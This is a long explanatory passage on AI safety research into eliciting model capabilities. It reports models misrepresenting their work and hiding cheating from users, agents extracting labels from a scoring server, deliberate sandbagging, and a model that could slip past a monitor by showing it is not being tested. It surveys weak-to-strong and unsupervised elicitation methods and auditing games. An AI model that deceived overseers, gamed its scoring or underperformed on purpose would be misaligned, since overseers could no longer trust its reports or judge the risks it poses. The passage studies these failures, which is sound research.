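All the rates are multiples of 2.5 per cent, which suggests a small test, so the gap between 45 and 37.5 per cent may be chance. The instruction had a much larger effect on Opus 4.7, which shows that the model could work on these tasks without cheating in many cases where it cheated by default. But someone had to know that cheating was the problem before writing the instruction.

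The 29 per cent figure comes from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and appears in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5. The rates for the earlier models GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex were 7 and 10 per cent. GPT-5.5 did nothing deceptive on Apollo's other tests for hidden misconduct, so the result concerns one task. It also measures something different from the Anthropic figure, because a model can cheat on a test and admit it, or leave the test alone and falsely report success.

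Results for newer models are mixed. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI predicts from simulated ChatGPT conversations that the model will misrepresent completed work about 30 per cent less often than GPT-5.5. But in simulated coding work inside the company, the most capable version, GPT-5.6 Sol, more often did things that a reasonable user would strongly object to. This category includes deleting data and getting around security controls as well as making things up. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the rate at about one task in 400. That is far below the rates on impossible tasks, which testers design to provoke bad behaviour.

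In one case from OpenAI's internal monitoring, GPT-5.6 Sol edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although its own reasoning showed that it had not. When someone challenged the claim, the model found that the script assigned the known target value and that the integral in the draft had never produced it. A reader who knew the expected value would have seen the result match it.

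The UK's AI Security Institute gave the same model machine-learning tasks and told it to reach impossibly good scores. OpenAI reports that the model often played down or omitted its cheating in the summary for the user, even though it called it cheating in its reasoning. Judges who see only the final message would therefore have less information about the cheating than the model itself. Cheating also makes ability harder to measure. METR, which estimates how long a task AI systems can complete, found so much cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol that it did not consider its estimate robust. The result depended heavily on how METR counted the attempts that broke the rules.

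OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, did much better. OpenAI (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra in coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty. When a search tool needed for a task was broken, Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking exercises in which they had to find a hidden string of text, and planted a second string in the surrounding test software, where they were not supposed to look. Sol made a substantial attack on this forbidden target in 55.4 per cent of attempts. Astra never did, and it solved the actual exercise in 1.3 per cent of attempts.

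OpenAI had not trained Astra on such planted targets, although it had penalised cheating in other tasks. So penalties for cheating that people or programs do recognise can carry over to unfamiliar situations. But in all of these tests, someone knew where the forbidden target was or that success was impossible, so the results don't show whether the improvement extends to errors that nobody at OpenAI would recognise. OpenAI cautions that finding no failures in a test doesn't establish reliability elsewhere.

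These results show that advanced models still claim successes they have not had. Where a grader believes such a claim, training on the grader's marks will reinforce it. But the results do not prove that biased human ratings caused the false claims. OpenAI suspects that misconduct increased from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 partly because the newer model is more persistent and keeps pursuing a task when it should stop. Automatic tests can also reward cheating if a model finds a way to pass them without doing the work.

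### What a low score fails to rule out

Developers also use elicitation to estimate how much harm a model could do. Redwood Research describes four steps. The developer chooses a measure of harm, such as the number of hidden weaknesses a model inserts into the company's code each month, and builds a similar task that is safe to run. The developer then tries to get the model's best performance on it and uses the result to estimate an upper limit on the harm in real use. If the elicitation misses part of the ability, the estimated limit is too low.

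Part of the danger comes from users who try to extract harmful help. To put an upper bound on that danger, a developer hires a red team to attack the model as those users would. The bound depends on the team having at least as much labour and skill as the users. A hundred full-time contractors are probably more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists who might use the model, and they can use every method that outsiders publish. A developer cannot hire a team that matches the whole research community, but it can repeat the test whenever methods improve, as long as the model stays on the developer's servers.

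The red team only has to recognise the model's abilities as well as the attackers it stands in for, who also have trouble recognising superhuman answers. This argument has a weak point, because attackers can try an answer to see whether it works, which safety testers often can't do without causing the harm.

A model may also cause harm without a malicious user, because something in real use brings out behaviour that the test did not. Redwood Research calls limiting this risk "generalization-bounding elicitation" and considers it harder to assess. In one of its examples, a model can identify who is behind an anonymous Twitter account from the style and content of the posts. A tester in a hurry is unlikely to find such a fact. In real use, the model could mention it to convince a monitoring system that it is not in a test, and then act without being flagged, even though no grader had ever recognised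 the ability.

An evaluator must defend three claims to conclude that a model's score after training is close to the best it can do. The first is that whatever holds the model back in the final test also holds it back in the training tasks, since otherwise training would not address it. The second is that the training signal penalises poor performance. The third is that, when it does, training removes the cause. An evaluator who is 90 per cent sure of each claim, given that the earlier ones hold, should be only about 73 per cent sure of all three.

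The claim about the training tasks is easiest to defend for general habits. A reluctance to help with dangerous requests, for example, will affect many tasks, so a few dangerous tasks in the training set should be enough to remove it. Deliberate underperformance on one important test, known as sandbagging, is harder to rule out.

Even a sound training signal may not remove the cause of poor performance. Demonstrations are expensive, and a handful may be too few. A model may also have acquired an ability in a way that developers cannot reproduce. Redwood Research imagines a model that learns from experience over a month of use by extending what it learned over days. Rewarding a month of learning directly would require very long training runs, which might not work at all.

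The claim that the signal penalises poor performance fails when graders cannot recognise competence. Redwood Research sees no reason to expect training to draw out behaviour that people can neither identify as competent nor demonstrate, and warns that training may instead teach a model to exploit the graders' mistakes. In the worked example above, only 8 per cent of the model's answers are correct after sixteen rounds, although it could reach 90 per cent.

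Training on gradable tasks might still elicit an ability that graders cannot recognise, as Astra's behaviour on the planted targets suggests. But the graders' marks on ungradable tasks would not show that the model had improved, so an evaluator could not use them as an upper limit on its ability.

### A week of grading for five minutes of work

Redwood Research thinks the problem may become serious only when models are far better than people, because people can concentrate their effort. If an AI agent produces an action in five minutes, a person can spend a 40-hour week, 480 times as long, evaluating that action or constructing it themselves.

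This is a strong reply for answers that are merely expensive to check, partly because people don't have to examine every answer so closely. Suppose that a week of work always reveals whether an answer is right, and that developers apply such an audit to a random fraction a of the answers. An audited answer scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and ordinary graders mark the rest, with the same 60 and 80 per cent approval as before. The expected scores are

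correct answer: 0.6 × (1 − a) + a

wrong answer: 0.8 × (1 − a)

The correct answer scores higher if the developers audit more than one answer in six. If a wrong answer scores minus five instead of zero when an auditor catches it, auditing about one in thirty is enough. This still takes a lot of labour, because one auditor completes about fifty audits a year, but a large company could afford it for an important ability.

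The calculation assumes that a week of study on each answer is enough for graders to identify the correct one. If it only improves their judgement, the result may differ. Suppose it raises approval of the correct answer from 60 to 70 per cent and lowers approval of the persuasive wrong answer from 80 to 75. Graders would still approve the wrong answer more often, and under the simple training procedure most of the model's answers would become wrong after 32 rounds instead of eight. If approval of the wrong answer fell to 65 per cent instead, training would move the model towards the correct one.

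Giving a grader a week helps to the extent that the grader lacks time. A week is enough to look up every citation in an essay or to test a program on unusual inputs, but an economist given a week still wouldn't know what would have happened under a different policy. Reviewers may also look carefully in the wrong places. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research agent that tests whether another model is scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to that model. The mistake would take seconds to fix once noticed, but a human researcher would be unlikely to make it, so a reviewer might never check for it.

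Graders' advantage in time also shrinks as agents take on longer work. If an agent works for eight hours, a grader would need 96 working weeks to keep the same ratio of 480 to one. Reviewers of AI research may well have less time per result than they do now because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, agents can produce more research than people can review without hurrying.

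## Can a model be trained well on a task for which no one has reliable labels?

When graders cannot recognise the right answer even after a week of study, more grading will not help. Researchers have therefore tried training models on poor labels, on labels for easier tasks only, or on no labels at all. In each case, they hope that pretraining has already given the model an internal representation of the right answer. If it has, training only has to get the model to report that answer rather than teach it the task, and this may take far less information than a correct label for every question.

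### Reporting the truth or reporting what people believe

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe the problem behind this hope in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine a model that predicts what cameras will show, and a planning program that searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that they showed happy people whatever was really happening. A model that predicts this footage correctly has in some sense taken the tampering into account, and the problem is how to get it to report the tampering to people.

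A model trained to answer questions about the scene could learn to report either what is happening or what a person who saw the footage would believe. Both rules give the same answers as long as the trainers label only events that they understand correctly, and *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out that training then does not favour the truthful rule. Mistaken labels make things worse, because they favour a model that repeats people's mistakes.

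*ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. A network has no component labeled "the people are safe", and the quantities it uses to predict the footage may not correspond to any human concept.

Which of the two rules a model learns is partly an empirical question, and researchers have studied it on tasks whose answers they know.

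### A weak teacher and a strong student

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), a team at OpenAI, replaced the human supervisor with a small model in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained the small model on correct labels, which made it a passable but flawed teacher, and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on the flawed labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels and took its score as the ceiling, the best that the larger model could do. Their measure of success is

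performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, the student 75 per cent and the ceiling model 85 per cent, the student has recovered (75 − 60)/(85 − 60) = 0.6 of the gap. A value of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a value of 1 means the flawed labels worked as well as correct ones.

A student model can be more accurate than its teacher only if it corrects more of the teacher's mistakes than it introduces. Suppose the teacher answers 60 of 100 yes/no questions correctly. The student could reach 75 by correcting 21 of the teacher's 40 mistakes and getting 6 questions wrong that the teacher got right. Training rewards the student for matching every label, including the wrong ones, so with unlimited data it should end up copying the teacher perfectly. But the data are limited, and the student may learn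 the truth more easily than the teacher's particular mistakes. Larger students did copy fewer of their teacher's mistakes than smaller ones.

The models came from the GPT-4 family and are now old. How much of the gap the students recovered depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions, such as sentiment and common sense | More than 0.2 even with very weak teachers, often above 0.5 for the largest students | A term that rewards confidence |
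| Chess puzzles | Close to 0 with the smallest teachers, above 0.4 for some small gaps between teacher and student | Intermediate models |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Extra training without preference labels |

The confidence term rewards the student for being sure of its prediction even when the teacher's label contradicts it. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median recovery on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It did slightly worse than plain training when the student was small. Burns and colleagues also had the teacher train a slightly larger model, which then labelled examples for a still larger one, and so on. This helped a good deal in chess, a little on the language tasks and not at all in predicting preferences.

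Preference prediction, the task closest to how developers train assistants, had the worst results. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human ratings would probably work poorly for superhuman models without further improvements. On the language tasks, by contrast, the ability may have been easy to bring out. The largest models often did about as well with five correctly labelled examples in the prompt as after full training on correct labels.

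Burns and colleagues also give two reasons why their set-up may be easier than the real problem. First, a future model will probably have a detailed representation of how people think, including their mistakes, so it could imitate a human teacher more easily than these students could imitate a small model. Second, the pretraining text included a lot of human writing about tasks like these, but nobody has written down superhuman answers for a model to learn from.

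Measuring either the ceiling or the student's true score requires correct answers, which are missing on the tasks where people would need the method. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this, and they limited the effect on their own results by setting aside their largest model and about half of the language tasks while they developed their methods. When the student was much stronger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it began to copy the teacher's mistakes. Using the correct answers to choose when to stop training raised recovery on the language tasks by about 15 percentage points, but this is impossible on a task without correct answers.

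In the worked example, someone without the correct answers would see only that the student disagrees with its teacher on 27 of the 100 questions. The student could be right on as many as 87 questions, if every disagreement is a correction, or as few as 33, if every one is a new mistake.

Developers often have reliable labels for easy versions of a task. They can train a model on those alone and hope it also performs well on hard versions, an approach called *easy-to-hard generalization*. For example, they might train a model to judge statements about which of two numbers is larger, then use it to judge long calculations. The easy labels contain few mistakes for the model to imitate. But because people know which of two numbers is larger, the labels fit the rule "say what a person would believe" just as well as the rule "say what is true".

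### Looking for truth among a model's internal numbers

*Unsupervised elicitation* uses no external labels, only structure found in the model itself. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early method of this kind, contrast-consistent search, which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

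The researchers turned each yes/no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads, for each text. The most obvious difference between the two is the last word, so they subtracted the average of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text and did the same for "No". A probe, here a simple weighted sum squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, then turned the activations into a probability that the text is true. If p⁺ is the probability for "Yes" and p⁻ the probability for "No", the search looks for the weights that minimise the average of

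(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left term measures inconsistency, because the two probabilities should add up to 1. A probe could minimise this term alone by outputting 0.5 for everything. The right term penalises this, because it is small only when one of the two probabilities is close to 0. A probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas one that outputs 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25.

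Burns and colleagues tested the method on ten sets of questions. Across five models, the probe was right 71.2 per cent of the time on average. Asking the models directly and correcting for any bias towards one answer gave 67.2 per cent, and a probe trained on correct labels gave 83.7. When prompts began with a series of wrongly answered questions, one model, UnifiedQA, tended to continue the pattern, and its accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. The probe on the same model, which uses its activations rather than its output, stayed accurate, at 83.8 per cent compared with 82.1 before.

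The formula does not determine whether a high value means true or false. The researchers used whichever reading scored better on the test questions, which requires a little ground truth, but they also describe a way to choose the reading without labels.

A more serious weakness is that a statement and its negation differ in many properties besides truth. Suppose every question mentions what a professor thinks the answer is. A probe that gives 1 to the text the professor agrees with and 0 to the other has a loss of zero, even if the professor is usually wrong. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the method implicitly assumes that knowledge is the most prominent difference left after the effect of the last word is removed, which need not be true.

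### Labels that a model can predict from one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, require much more agreement than that between a statement and its negation. Their method, *internal coherence maximization*, looks for a whole set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. If someone marks a list of claims according to whether they are mathematically correct, a model that understands mathematics can guess a hidden mark from the rest. It would do worse if the marks were random. The method scores a set of labels by

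α × (sum over all examples of log P(label, given the example and all other labels)) − number of contradictions

A contradiction occurs, for example, when the set marks two different answers to the same sum as correct. The search for a high score goes as follows:

1. Choose a few examples, typically eight, and label them at random.
2. Pick another example, preferably one with a logical connection to those already labelled, and give it the label that the model considers most likely in view of the others.
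3. Repair contradictions by trying the consistent combinations of labels and keeping the best one.
4. Keep the change if it raises the score. If it lowers the score by d, keep it only with probability e^(−d/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on.
5. Repeat, returning to earlier labels as well, and finally train the model on the result.

The researchers start with α at 50, so the score rises by about 29 when the model's probability for a single label goes from 0.5 to 0.9, while a contradiction lowers it by only a point or two. This is probably why the search left many contradictions until they added the separate repair step. The search occasionally accepts a worse set of labels to avoid getting stuck. With the published settings, a change that lowers the score by 10 points has a 37 per cent chance of being accepted at the first step and about a 0.04 per cent chance at the thousandth.

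Wen and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3 models that had only been pretrained. The models had to judge solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and which of two assistant responses was more helpful and harmless (Alpaca). They also had to say which of two blog posts a man had written. People got this right only 60 per cent of the time, but the bloggers had stated their gender, so the researchers could check the models' answers without relying on a grader's judgement. The researchers stress that they wanted to study a superhuman ability, not to make models better at guessing gender.

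The table gives accuracy in per cent after training on labels from different sources:

| Task | Model's own labels | Reference labels | Labels from GPT-4o | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 77.0 | 78.1 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| Common misconceptions | 90.9 | 92.0 | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Helpful and harmless responses | 68.0 | 65.5 (one person's label per example) | 65.2 | 53.0 |
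| Author's gender | 79.7 | 80.5 | 77.0 | not reported |

For the last column, unlike the others, the researchers trained only a probe and reported the best result from any layer of the network. On the first three tasks, the untrained models often did no better than guessing when asked directly, even with a carefully designed prompt.

Wen and colleagues write that they were at first very sceptical because their results looked too good to be true. They ran the method again on a copy of the data with the labels deleted, and one of them independently reproduced the findings with different code and a base model from Anthropic. To check whether any labels of similar accuracy would have worked as well, they randomly corrupted correct labels until the labels were only as accurate as the model's own. Models trained on the corrupted labels did considerably worse. They cannot rule out that test questions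 had appeared in Llama's pretraining data, because they had no access to that data.

Mutual predictability seems to matter more than consistency. Without the consistency check, accuracy on the misconceptions fell only moderately, but on the comparison of responses the search nearly always ended by giving every example the same label, which makes each label easy to predict from the others.

To show a limit of the method, the researchers imagined a person who prefers poems that mention the sun. When they asked a model which of two poems was better, its labels matched that person's taste no more often than chance, because mentioning the sun has little to do with the model's idea of good poetry. Unsupervised elicitation can only bring out a concept that stands out to the model, so the task description has to identify the right one.

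The largest trial involved Claude 4 Sonnet. The researchers used a version of the method to label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on the labels, and used the reward model to train an assistant. On average, this assistant scored about the same as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Another Anthropic reward model scored the responses, so the comparison reflects that model's ratings rather than how often the responses are correct.

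### Three difficulties that ordinary tests leave out

In most of these experiments, truth was a prominent feature of the questions, the data contained similar numbers of true and false statements, and every question had an answer. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed these advantages one at a time in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Fabien Roger, a coauthor, also worked on internal coherence maximization.

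The researchers used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and had them answer without written reasoning. The prompting methods included asking directly and "bootstrapped" prompting, in which the model's earlier answers serve as examples for the next round. An earlier study had found that bootstrapped prompting produces labels about as accurate as those from internal coherence maximization with much less computation, so the researchers used it as a substitute. They also trained probes in three ways: by contrast-consistent search, by finding the direction in which the activations for the two versions of a statement differ most (principal component analysis, or PCA), and by easy-to-hard generalization from statements about which of two numbers is larger. Prompts and probes with access to correct labels provided upper bounds for comparison.

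**Other prominent features.** Canavan and colleagues took pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and added a sentence in which a professor endorsed a randomly chosen one of the two answers. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the researchers instead added exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution, and within 2 when they changed the tense of its verbs. They suspect a professor's opinion stands out more to the model than punctuation or grammar.

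Specifying the intended label in the prompt often didn't help. One test used political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, labeled for both accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched the leaning labels more closely than the accuracy labels, as they should. But when it asked whether the statement was factually correct, this was still true of every method except ensembles of PCA probes. Similarly, when the prompt asked whether a comment from a news site was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting produced labels that matched the comment's toxicity about as well as they matched its sexual explicitness, or better.

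Lopsided training data should cause trouble for probes that subtract averages. Someone looking for malicious code, for example, will mostly have harmless code to train on. If every claim in the training data is true, adding "True" always makes a correct text and adding "False" always makes an incorrect one. The difference between correct and incorrect texts is then the same as the difference between the two words, so subtracting the averages removes both.

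The contrast-consistent and PCA probes did much worse, as expected, when the training data contained only correct solutions to mathematics problems. But they did as well as with balanced data or better when it contained only incorrect solutions, which surprised the researchers because the argument for expecting a decline applies to both cases.

They then tested the methods on sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. Each score is the chance that a method ranks a random harmless sequence as safer than a random malicious one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When 99 or 100 per cent of the training sequences were harmless, the easy-to-hard probe on the larger model scored 0.87, and no other method exceeded 0.75. The probe had been trained only on statements about numbers, so the proportion of harmless sequences couldn't affect it. On the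 smaller model it scored 0.67, while contrast-consistent search with balanced data reached 0.75. The scores may also partly reflect who wrote the commands. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58 per cent of the harmless sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so a method could have detected that model's writing instead of malicious behaviour.

**Questions without a factual answer.** Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with normative political claims, such as the claim that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. A good method would give extreme scores to the mathematics and middling ones to the politics. They measured this by

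relative confidence = ½ × variance of the mathematics scores / variance of all scores

where half of all scores come from each kind of question. If both kinds have the same average, the result is 0.9 when the political scores vary a ninth as much as the mathematics scores, and 0.5 when they vary equally. Every method without correct labels came out below 0.6, including some that were good at telling right from wrong mathematics. Some probes lowered their result in another way, by learning to separate mathematics from politics and giving the two kinds different average scores. Mixing such different questions is artificial, as the researchers acknowledge, but the same failure would matter for an ambiguous research question to which a model gives a confident answer.

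### Combining methods

Canavan and colleagues had hoped that combinations would do better. An unsupervised method may find the features that stand out in the hard questions, and labelled easy questions may show which of those features represents truth. So they trained probes on a weighted sum of the contrast-consistent loss for the hard questions and the ordinary loss for the easy ones.

They also built ensembles of 128 or 256 probes, since one of many probes might track the truth even if the most prominent one does not. In one version, the probes vote, and any probe that disagrees with the emerging consensus on most examples has its votes reversed. This helps when many probes track the truth weakly, but it can also amplify a common mistake. Another version weights each probe by how well it ranks the easy questions, using a formula that gives a probe scoring 0.9 about twenty times the weight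 of one scoring 0.6.

The combinations helped in some cases but solved none of the three difficulties. Ensembles of PCA probes were the only methods that judged the accuracy of political statements as instructed. None of the combinations was appropriately cautious about the normative claims, and on the malicious commands none matched plain easy-to-hard training on the larger model. The researchers also tried the remedy from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, which groups similar examples before subtracting averages, but it made no appreciable difference when a professor's opinion was present.

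The study tested simple probes and prompts, not weak-to-strong training or methods that retrain the whole model. The full version of internal coherence maximization might also be more robust than the simpler substitute tested. Even so, several different methods made the same kind of mistake, so high scores on ordinary tests are not enough reason to trust a method under the harder conditions.

### AI agents in search of a better method

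In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried to speed up research on the weak-to-strong problem by giving it to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher model had half a billion parameters, and the student had four billion. The agents devised methods, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. For each method, a server returned the share of the performance gap it had recovered.

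Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a set of chat preferences, the kind of task on which the 2023 experiments had produced the worst results. Their best result was 0.23. The agents then reached 0.97 in five days, with a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000.

One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.93, combines ideas from both lines of research. It runs contrast-consistent search on the student's activations to find a probe, and uses the teacher's labels to settle which end of the probe's scale means "true", since the search can't determine this by itself. It then trains the student mainly on examples where the probe and the teacher agree, because comparing the two helps to identify the teacher's mistakes. Finally, it adjusts the student so that its preferences are confident and don't depend on which of two responses comes first.

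The agents' success did not fully carry over to other tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that their best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in judging mathematics but only 0.47 in judging code. Another method recovered 0.75 in mathematics and made the student worse on code. In a trial with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system, one of the agents' methods brought no significant improvement. Anthropic describes this method as the agents' most effective, but the technical account by Wen and colleagues identifies it as one that had recovered 0.78 on the small models. Wen and colleagues suspect that they did not elicit the larger model's preferences well enough, since they tried only one simple way of asking it to choose.

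The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some extracted correct labels from the scoring server, which an agent can do by changing one answer and resubmitting. With 1,000 test questions and a gap of 25 percentage points between teacher and ceiling, a changed answer moves the score by 0.004, up if the new answer is right and down if it is wrong. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified such entries, but the researchers had not foreseen any of these tricks.

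Even honest agents relied on ground truth, because they could submit as often as they liked and every submission was scored against correct labels. Wen and colleagues concede that their test set in effect became part of the search, which is why the results on new tasks are more informative than the 0.97. Nobody could run such a search directly on a task without reliable labels. Researchers would have to develop a method on tasks that have them and then trust it on the task that doesn't. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports that agents have since had success with another problem that researchers can score.

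### Failures that leave no trace

Canavan and colleagues warn that in real use an unsupervised method could fail without anyone noticing. They give the example of a method meant to detect when AI systems break the law in ways that people would miss. If the method instead learned to flag whatever a lawyer would object to, its verdicts would be confident and consistent, and lawyers who spot-checked them would find nothing wrong. A method that really detected law-breaking would do worse on that check, just as an accurate model scores worse against a faulty answer key.

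The methods' own measures of success would not reveal the problem either. Contrast-consistent search can reach zero loss with labels that follow a professor's opinion, and labels that follow political leaning may well be easy to predict from one another. Yang and colleagues argue similarly that training rewards in general become more vulnerable to miscalibration and correlated errors the less they depend on independent evidence. People misled by persuasive answers can discover their mistake when better evidence turns up. Better evidence could also expose the mistake here, but someone would have to look for it, and they have little reason to do so when the method appears to work.

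Developers can reduce the risk by testing methods under conditions as difficult as those of the intended use, as Canavan and colleagues recommend. Some tasks beyond human ability can still serve as tests because the answers become known in another way. Guessing the author of a blog post is one example, and predicting the results of unpublished experiments would be another. Success on many such tasks would be much better evidence than success on school mathematics, though a task with no answer key could still contain a distracting feature that the tests lacked.

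### Why the methods' developers are hopeful

Burns and colleagues found it encouraging that students trained only to imitate their teachers often outperformed them. They believed their experiments gave researchers a way to make steady progress on a problem that had mostly been discussed in theory, but they did not present their methods as finished solutions.

Internal coherence maximization gives a further reason for hope because it worked better with a more capable model. On the misconceptions test, it fell moderately short of correct labels with an 8-billion-parameter model and roughly matched them with a 70-billion-parameter model. If this trend continues, elicitation could become easier as models become more capable than their graders. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* also argues that mutual predictability probably enforces many subtle kinds of consistency that nobody could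 write down as logical rules. This partly answers the objection that too many features satisfy a simple rule about negation, though features such as political leaning may also pass the stricter test.

Under one proposal, people would write the principles that an assistant should follow, the model would label which responses follow them, and people would check whether it had interpreted the principles as intended. This would require less human judgement, but the check would still depend on people recognising a misinterpretation.

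Anthropic has a more ambitious plan. If agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked across many fields, developers could use it to train those agents to judge fuzzier research, which has no score. The plan depends on methods developed on tasks with labels also working on tasks without them. This is uncertain because the agents had mixed results on new tasks.

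## How can one tell whether a model is holding back?

Weak-to-strong training and unsupervised elicitation both assume that the model is not working against them. But a model might underperform on purpose (sandbag), for example because a high score on a test of dangerous skills would lead its developers to restrict or retrain it.

A test score alone cannot show whether a model is holding back. If a model answers 30 of 100 virology questions correctly, it may not know the other 70 answers, or it may know them and withhold them. It may also know them but respond badly to the prompt without intending to fail. Some older models, for example, gave worse answers to users who said they were uneducated.

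### What would separate the three explanations

A single better result shows that the model was able to do better, as long as the prompt did not itself supply the ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) allow a prompt that tells the model to translate like a professional, but not one that includes a French–English dictionary.

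Evidence of intent comes mostly from the circumstances in which a model fails. A clumsy question format should hurt performance in safety tests and ordinary use alike. If the score drops only when the prompt looks like a safety test, or only when the prompt says that a high score will have bad consequences for the model, sandbagging becomes the better explanation. Written reasoning in which the model plans to answer wrongly is more direct evidence, but not every model writes its plans down. It is also not always clear what counts as sandbagging. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that developers can cause hidden underperformance by accident, when they try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge and the knowledge survives.

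A multiple-choice score far below chance suggests that a model is holding back. On 100 questions with four options each, a person who guesses gets about 25 right, and only about one guesser in 7,000 gets 10 or fewer. Unless the questions are designed to mislead, a model that scores 10 probably recognises the right answers and avoids them. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.3-70B got only 6.5 per cent of school science questions right when told to underperform. However, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that a pilot with small models found no such scores. One of them, Llama-3-8B, instead chose option E or F 58 per cent of the time. A model that makes the mistakes a weaker model would make shows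 neither an unusually low score nor a preference for certain option positions.

### Test models with a known hidden ability

To test an elicitation method, researchers need a model that they know has a hidden capability. Greenblatt and colleagues built such models, called *password-locked models*, by training them to imitate a strong model when the prompt contains a password and a weak model otherwise. The elicitation method then has to restore the strong performance without the password. Researchers can score the method by how much it closes the gap between the model's performance without the password and with it, much as Burns and colleagues scored their student models.

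The 2024 experiments used models with about seven billion parameters. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter provides much less information than a full solution. Training on one kind of problem also unlocked performance on others, including some that the researchers had locked with a different password.

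Fine-tuning worked less well when the demonstrations came from a weaker model, Llama 7B. The locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but worse than they were with the password, and more demonstrations of this quality did not close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore warned that fine-tuning may be unreliable for abilities that exceed those of human demonstrators. Reinforcement learning could still recover most of the performance, as long as somebody could recognise good answers and the poor demonstrations gave the model a decent start.

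Noise injection, another method from 2024, needs no demonstrations. The tester adds small random numbers to a model's weights (the numbers that training sets). This normally makes a model worse, so an improvement suggests that the noise has disrupted whatever was keeping the score down. Early experiments found such improvements in models that researchers had prompted or trained to sandbag. Later results were much weaker. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) tested eleven password-locked models and found that noise recovered between 0 and 3 per cent of the gap.

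### Testers who did not know which models were locked

In a real evaluation, testers don't know whether a model is hiding an ability. Taylor and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, reproduced this uncertainty in an auditing game. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two sandbagged on at least one kind of test, where each scored at least 10 percentage points higher when given its password. The other three did not sandbag but had odd features that might arouse suspicion. A blue team of similar size had to identify which models were sandbagging and on which tests. It could compare each model with a small one that it knew did not sandbag.

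The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and apply probes for deception to the models' activations. It then had another 80 hours, when it could also train the models on up to 16 correct demonstrations per test. To win, it had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90 per cent to both sandbaggers and at most 50 per cent to the honest models.

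| Model | What it was | Estimate without training | Estimate with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking exercises only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest small model with extra layers that did nothing | 95% | 95% |

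The blue team got one model right in the first round and two in the second. After the first round, the team wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Inability can easily look like sandbagging. The blue team wrongly thought that another model, Yew, was holding back, because it had the parameter count of a larger model but only the ability of a small one.

The probes had pointed to sandbagging in one of the models, and the blue team would have done somewhat better if it had relied on them more. But the probes also reacted to harmless quirks such as the double negatives, and the team had no good way to tell which reactions indicated sandbagging.

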